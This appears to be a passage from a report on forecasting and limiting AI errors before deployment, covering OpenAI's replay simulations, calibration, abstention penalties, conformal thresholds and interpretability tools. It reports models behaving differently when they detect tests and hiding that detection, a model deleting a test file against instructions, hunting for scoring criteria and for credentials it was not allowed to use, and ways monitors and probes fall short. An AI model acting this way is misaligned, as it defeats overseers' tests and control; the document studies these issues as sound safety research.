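Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This split favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong when the change is large. But large changes are also the ones a developer most needs to know about. A sensible developer would start from the old rate and investigate if the simulation predicts a large change.

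The simulation predicted six of nine behaviours more accurately than the hard prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the data after seeing the outcome. The forecasts they registered before release were not significantly more accurate than either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the forecast of no change (p = 0.64).

### The calculator hacking error

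Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The researchers found it when they ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the actual release if the method had existed then.

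The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behaviour. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's level, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

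### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Those are the right conversations, so any gap between that replay and the real rate comes from the environment, apart from chance. The gap between replaying GPT-5.4 on old conversations and on new ones shows the effect of the conversations. The two effects multiply:

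forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

If the old conversations double the estimate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed.

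A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with the rates already known. Changes in what users ask are harder to foresee. They had little effect between these models, but the models were similar and came out a few months apart. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract quite different requests.

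Rates also vary while a model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during that period. Because the real rate depends on when someone measures it, recent conversations are probably a better basis for a forecast than a long history.

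Comparing the forecast with the outcome cannot reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both numbers. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, but at rates this low, even a very accurate grader could raise more false alarms than there are real cases. To detect some kinds of deception, the grader also has to read the model's written reasoning, so the measurement would fail if that reasoning stopped showing what the model was doing.

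### What the simulation can't measure

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. For rarer failures, developers need the extrapolation and importance sampling methods described earlier, or tests designed to provoke the failure.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. The researchers also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any new misbehaviour that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more examples in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption is the discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

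The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, so it won't show what happens after a wrong answer leads the user to ask a worse question. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose early mistake affects everything it does afterwards.

Tool calls are the hardest part of a conversation to replay. An agent may look up hundreds of files and records that have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead uses a second model to simulate the tools' responses.

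Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a third model the real and simulated versions of each task and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model that invented the responses the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. After that, the third model picked the simulation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice differences. Code is also unusually easy to restore to an earlier state, which may not be true of a hospital's appointment system.

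### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published such forecasts for later models, but they are hard to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment rules before other safeguards acted. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) does not score those forecasts, because the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison. It forecasts a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reports no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 must therefore come from a change in how OpenAI measured the rate.

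The July card handles bias in the simulation better by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so that errors affecting both cancel out. It also replays GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For ChatGPT, it lists four changes as significant, including a rise in disallowed sexual content from 50 to 70 per 100,000 replies. But OpenAI used a lenient threshold that allows false alarms in up to one in ten comparisons. With about 20 behaviours, chance alone could produce two of the four changes.

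In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real internal use. This supports the method, although the card doesn't give a forecast and an outcome for each behaviour, as the original study did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports only a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, with no forecast for ChatGPT conversations. In the simulation, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, though references to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety outside the company.

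### Public conversations and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

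Forecasts from the WildChat simulation were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. An outsider who measures 10 cases per 100,000 should therefore expect a real rate of roughly 4 to 24 per 100,000, though it will sometimes fall outside that range. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

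Evaluators outside a company usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average forecasting error for misaligned behaviour was 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was larger for some behaviours. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with more models, found that forecasting errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning. Concealed uncertainty matters in medicine because a confident answer may discourage a doctor from checking it.

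WildChat is weakest on behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents. The weakness is clear, but the exact multiple must depend heavily on how one averages, since the average error across all misaligned behaviour was only 3.6.

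They also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that both rankings may simply reflect common faults such as overconfidence, and that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. Repeating the test with a different grader hardly changed the order, but that grader also came from OpenAI.

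For now, public conversations can help outsiders rank models and spot large problems in ordinary chat, but they can't confirm that a particular failure is rare enough for a high-stakes use. Outsiders also depend on companies to show how closely the public results match private ones, and the comparison described here covers only OpenAI's models.

### From ordinary chat to a hospital or a court

The ChatGPT forecasts are very weak evidence of a model's error rate in a hospital or a court. The study left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A hospital or law firm would probably use a business account or a direct connection, and much of its work would involve documents.

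The study's 20 behaviours don't include honest mistakes, such as a wrong dose or a misread statute, so even a perfect forecast of all 20 rates wouldn't show how often a model makes them. The "fabricated facts" behaviour covers only cases where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model cites a court case that doesn't exist and shows no doubt in its reasoning, the reply isn't counted.

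The method itself could transfer, since OpenAI describes it as suitable for any property of a model in use. A hospital could replay its own past prescription requests, with each patient's record as it stood at the time, and ask pharmacists to judge the new model's decisions. If they found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the error rate. Checking only the cases where the model and the original doctor disagreed would save time, but it would miss any error that both had made.

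The hospital would also need to replay past requests through the model it already uses and compare the results with that model's known errors, as OpenAI does to check its simulation. A hospital introducing its first model has no earlier model's errors to compare against. Its old requests were also written for doctors, who could ring the patient about anything unclear, so the first real requests to the model may differ from them.

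## Making a model signal when it may be wrong

Marking the answers most likely to be wrong makes a model's mistakes easier for a hospital to tolerate, even though it doesn't make the model more accurate. Suppose a model handles 1,000 prescription requests and gets 100 wrong. If pharmacists check 200 requests at random, they will see about 20 of the errors, and the other 800 requests will still have an error rate of about 10%. If they instead check the 200 requests on which the model reports the least confidence, and those contain 76 of the errors, the same amount of work leaves only 24 errors among the other 800, or 3%.

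The signal can come from asking the model how confident it is, or from asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. Researchers also look for signs of error in the model's internal activity, which the next section covers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model has good calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It has good discrimination if it gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured both in their study of agents. For calibration, they sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

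calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

where *n*_b of the *N* answers fall in group *b*. For discrimination, they took every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. If ties count as half, a model whose confidence has nothing to do with its accuracy scores 0.5, and one that always ranks right answers above wrong ones scores 1.

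The table shows three invented models that each get 900 of the 1,000 prescription requests right. All three are right on 776 of the 800 easier requests (97%) and 124 of the 200 harder ones (62%).

| | Confidence on the 800 | Confidence on the 200 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Model D | 97% | 62% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.070 |
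| Model E | 99% | 95% | 8.2 points | 0.81 | 0.093 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, because it always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, but its confidence scores don't help the pharmacists decide which requests to check. Model E is badly overconfident on the harder requests but ranks the requests in the same order as Model D. A hospital that sends the 200 lowest-ranked requests to pharmacists would therefore do equally well with Model D or Model E, but if it trusted every answer above 90% confidence, it would miss all of Model E's errors.

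The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and only Model D does well.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, the set of open-ended assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Both were slightly worse on harder GAIA tasks.

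The Princeton researchers take the progress in calibration as a sign that deliberate training works, and suggest that developers have not yet aimed for better discrimination. But rising accuracy may explain part of the progress. If an agent always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 45 points to 15, although it is no better at telling when it is wrong. The discrimination results are also uncertain, because an accurate agent fails only a few of the 26 airline tasks. In addition, an agent that is confident in a right answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and calibration improved clearly when the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks.

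### Why models guess

Models would be easier to rely on if they said "I don't know" whenever they didn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that pretraining and post-training both push them to guess instead. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and accurate.

Their argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes its own statements then has a lower limit:

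error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above that cutoff and how often they occur in the training text. It measures a weak kind of calibration, that of the probabilities of text, not of the confidence a model reports to a user. Pretraining normally keeps δ small, because if the gap were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

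For example, if the model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and the model rejects every date because each falls below it. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate on the test is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula then gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, on the model's error rate when it names a date. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

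Kalai and colleagues use a method from the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many facts of this kind a model will encounter. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only bird of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

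The result applies to facts that follow no pattern. It doesn't explain why models invent references to scientific articles, since people usually mention an article in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models store these references poorly, much as a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens is bad at counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling out the word first. Models also repeat errors in their training text.

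The result also does not make false statements inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. Post-training could make a language model behave more like this, but most benchmarks discourage it by giving no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

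*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the table comes from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer.

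### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. The penalty rises to 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and to 99 at 0.99, which might suit a drug dose.

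One objection, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users seldom state a threshold. Another is that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful replies such as "probably in the autumn". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues, in an essay described in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, that the change could greatly increase costs and that users may leave a service that keeps admitting it isn't sure. That is plausible for a consumer chatbot, but a hospital has good reason to pay for a model that abstains.

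A more basic problem is that models may not follow the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 factual questions. On a subset of 500, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase in the threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

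These models may be poor at estimating how likely they are to be right, but Moon found that they barely followed the threshold even when given that probability. In another test, the prompt supplied a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. A high rate of abstention is therefore poor evidence that a model is responding to the risk of an error.

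Larger models are better at signalling when they may be wrong. In the *Nature* experiments, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### Recent models on factual questions

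Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions that already penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1 point, and answering improves a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

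Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall in 2026 but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. That second ranking uses what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Some of the answers may have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passes certain requests to Opus 4.8, which answered about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests.

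Newer models score much better. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with 79% of the questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of those it doesn't get right. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis earlier reported 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which gives about 73% by the same calculation. The current edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 57% and 73% are not strictly comparable.

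Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. A high rate can also be misleading, because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that knows 79% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 57% of the rest makes errors on 12% of all questions, while one that knows 30% and guesses wrongly on 20% of the rest makes errors on 14%.

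Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, Fable 5.2's answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, though the model might abstain more if the question stated the penalty. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% that got only half the questions right would answer 2% of all the questions wrongly and score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32. If a person can easily take over the task, the less knowledgeable model could well be safer.

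### Trading coverage for accuracy

An operator can use ordinary software, rather than the model itself, to apply a confidence threshold and send every case below it to a person, as a prescription-renewal programme in Utah does with physicians. The share of cases that the model still handles alone is its coverage. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on those cases but also lowers coverage.

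In the example at the start of this section, passing on 200 of the 1,000 requests left 80% coverage and a 3% error rate. The table extends the example to other thresholds, with invented figures.

| Requests passed to pharmacists | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 90% | 52 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 80% | 24 | 3% |
| 400 | 60% | 9 | 1.5% |
| 700 | 30% | 3 | 1% |

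The first 200 checks find 76 errors, but the next 500 find only 21. The remaining errors are ones the model made with high confidence, so a hospital that needs an error rate of 0.1% may not reach it at any useful coverage. Improving the model's ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones would help more than raising the threshold.

The 3% also leaves out the pharmacists' own mistakes. If they catch 90% of the errors that reach them, they miss about 8 of the 76, and patients receive about 32 wrong decisions instead of 24. The model was already right on 124 of the 200 requests the pharmacists check, so for each error they see, they also make one or two needless checks that delay patients.

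### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the threshold so that the rate of undetected errors stays below a target on average. The hospital first collects *n* past cases on which experts have established the right answer, called calibration cases. For each possible threshold, it counts the errors that the model would have made without review, meaning wrong answers with confidence at or above the threshold. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

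(unreviewed errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 2.5%, the hospital can allow 24 unreviewed errors, because 25/1,001 is just under 2.5%. In the example, that means passing 200 requests to pharmacists.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next patient, whose result nobody knows yet. The method assumes the worst case, in which the model is wrong about this patient with high confidence. If the hospital knew the result, it could choose a threshold that kept unreviewed errors to at most a fraction α of all 1,001 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of being an unreviewed error would then be at most α. Assuming the worst can only make the threshold stricter, which never adds unreviewed errors, so the guarantee still holds.

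The guarantee covers unreviewed errors as a share of all cases (24 in 1,000), not as a share of those the model handles alone (24 in 800). It also holds only on average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. The hospital could test the threshold on fresh cases. If the model again made 24 errors in 800, the Wilson interval for its error rate would run from 2.0% to 4.4%. An average over all patients can still hide a much higher error rate in some groups, such as patients with poor kidney function.

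Even if none of the calibration cases is an unreviewed error, the formula requires at least 999 cases for a target of 1 in 1,000 and 99,999 for a target of 1 in 100,000. The rule of three requires about three times as many because it gives 95% confidence that the error rate is within the limit, while conformal risk control keeps the rate within the limit only on average.

The most important assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Moon's experiments, which used a simpler kind of threshold, show what can happen when they don't. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and had software withhold answers whose probability fell below the threshold. When the conversion was based on the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat instructing the model to reply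 with an answer or "I abstain" at a threshold of 0.5. When Moon based the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A hospital faces the same risk when it takes on a new group of patients or the developer updates the model, and would then need to collect new calibration cases.

### Voting among repeated answers

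An operator can also run a model several times on the same question and take the most common answer. If each run independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority answer from five runs is right about 84% of the time. The size of the majority also gives a measure of confidence, and the operator can send cases where the runs disagree to a person.

Voting works badly when the wrong answers agree. *07 LLM Ensembles* distinguishes questions that lead many people or models to the same wrong answer, which it calls deceptive, from questions that produce random guesses. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of giving the right answer. If the other 60% is spread over many different answers, the right one will usually get the most votes. If it all falls on one wrong answer, a majority of five runs is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Unanimous answers are also unreliable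 in that case, because 88% of them are wrong.

The *Nature* experiments included a simple version of this check. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table gives the results before and after the check, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
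|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one-third for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model had made twice. All four models also lost some right answers, so each would rank lower on accuracy with the check than without it. But with a penalty of just 1 point for each wrong answer, the check improved every model's score.

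Voting among repeated runs of a model would correct almost no errors where its results hardly vary, as with GPT-6.2 Astra on the simple tasks described earlier. Using different companies' models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and on those tasks the models tended to fail on the same prompts.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a test of six such safeguards, in which voting and self-correction did not correct wrong answers and only withheld doubtful records. InfoQ recommends replacing the model's answer with a direct lookup wherever possible. This would suit errors caused by outdated Australian rules, which made up most of the traceable errors in *AusClinBench*. A model that has learned an old dose limit may repeat it in every run, but a program that reads the limit from an up-to-date database will give the current one.

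## What interpretability adds to testing before release

The tests described so far judge a model by its outputs, but these can mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it. The model may mention this recognition, which researchers call evaluation awareness, in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may show only in its internal computations. Interpretability lets developers examine those computations for evaluation awareness and other causes of failure.

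### Why a recognised test can mislead

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it treats as tests and in 2% of the cases it treats as real. If it treats 90% of a developer's test cases as tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. In a hospital where it treats every case as real, the rate is 2%, about seven times as high. A longer test would only make the 0.29% estimate more precise.

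The bias can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model took an unauthorised action after its internal activity suggested that it thought its environment was fake. These cases also point to the danger that a model could mistake a real system for a simulation and do damage.

Evaluation awareness matters most for behaviour that depends on how the model interprets its situation, such as following a harmful instruction or hiding a failure. A model that has learned an outdated drug dose will probably state it whether or not it detects a test.

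Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or whether its behaviour changed as a result.

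Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, found that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible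 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A model could in theory evade testing without recognising a test, by misbehaving so rarely that a short test would miss it. Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, could act this rarely on request. Researchers told it to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. That would be about 40 times in 4,000 runs, but the model never took the action unless the prompt contained a random code or explained how to make a random choice. With that explanation, it took the action 18 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar results for two earlier models, so this kind of evasion seems difficult for these models.

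### Probes

As a model processes text, each layer calculates a long list of numbers for each token. This list, called an activation, carries information about the text and about what the model is likely to write next. A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and scores it for one concept chosen in advance.

To build a probe for evaluation awareness, Anthropic generated prompts that described a situation as a test and matching prompts that described the same situation without saying so. The researchers recorded the activations for both sets and subtracted one average from the other:

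*w* = average activation for test prompts − average activation for other prompts

To score a new activation *a*, the probe computes *w* · *a* by multiplying each number in *w* by the matching number in *a* and adding up the results. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the average activation is (3, 1) for test prompts and (1, 2) for the others, *w* is (2, −1). The test average scores 5 and the other average scores 0. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so its prompt looks more like a test.

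Researchers can check a probe by counting its misses and false alarms on labelled examples they held back when building it. But a probe built from prompts that contain the words "this is a test" may detect those words rather than whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic found that its probe's results were somewhat noisy and correlated only weakly with those from translating activations into text, a method described below.

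A developer could build a probe for false statements in the same way, using matched true and false sentences. At best, it would catch statements that the model represents as false. If a model has learned the wrong dose limit, its activations may not distinguish that limit from a correct one. The probe would therefore be better suited to finding test results the model has invented than errors it has learned as fact.

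### Features

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, instead breaks each activation down into parts called features:

*a* ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and each *s* is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training rewards the network for rebuilding the activation accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The result is a short list of active features for each token.

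The features have no names at first, so researchers name each one by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to write. They can then check the name on new texts, or change the feature's strength and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and regularly sampled records of the model's work. They flagged a record if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged records into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

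In one flagged record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to score it. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that it found this way. A top-1% cutoff flags about 1% of ordinary records for each feature even when nothing is wrong, so the share of flagged records is not an error rate.

A list of features can also be incomplete. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Translating the activations into text suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no feature for that reasoning appeared. Anthropic suspects that its sparse autoencoder may have been too small to learn one.

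### Steering

Probes and features show that a concept is present in a model's activity, but not that it affects the output. To find out, researchers change the activity and run the model again, which is called steering. They take a list of numbers *v* that represents a concept, such as a probe's *w* or a feature's *d*, and add a multiple of it to each activation:

new activation = *a* + strength × *v*

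A positive strength amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The researchers then compare the steered model's answers with those of the unchanged model. They also steer with unrelated concepts, because any disturbance might change the model's behaviour. Anthropic used pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station" for this purpose.

Anthropic used steering to suppress three concepts in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview: recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The steering was about as strong as it could be while the model still produced normal text. The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed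 little. Even with the concepts suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour less often than Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Other work has found an effect in the same direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. The size of the effect is less certain, because steering may suppress only part of the model's recognition that it is being tested and may also disturb other computations.

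Steering also shows that a feature's name can be a poor guide to its effect. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it didn't have permission to use. When researchers amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less often because it refused to continue more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means. Developers therefore can't assume that less activity in an "unsafe code" feature always means safer behaviour.

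### Translating activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, turn an activation into a description that people can read. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation and writes a short text. The second sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Researchers train both together to make the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation as small as possible:

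reconstruction error = ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

If the second copy can rebuild the activation well, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. But the text may not mean what a reader would think it means, because training doesn't directly reward clarity or truth, and the two copies could develop a partly private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions separately and found that they became more informative during training in all three models. For example, the descriptions could reveal a user's occupation when the context implied it. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods.

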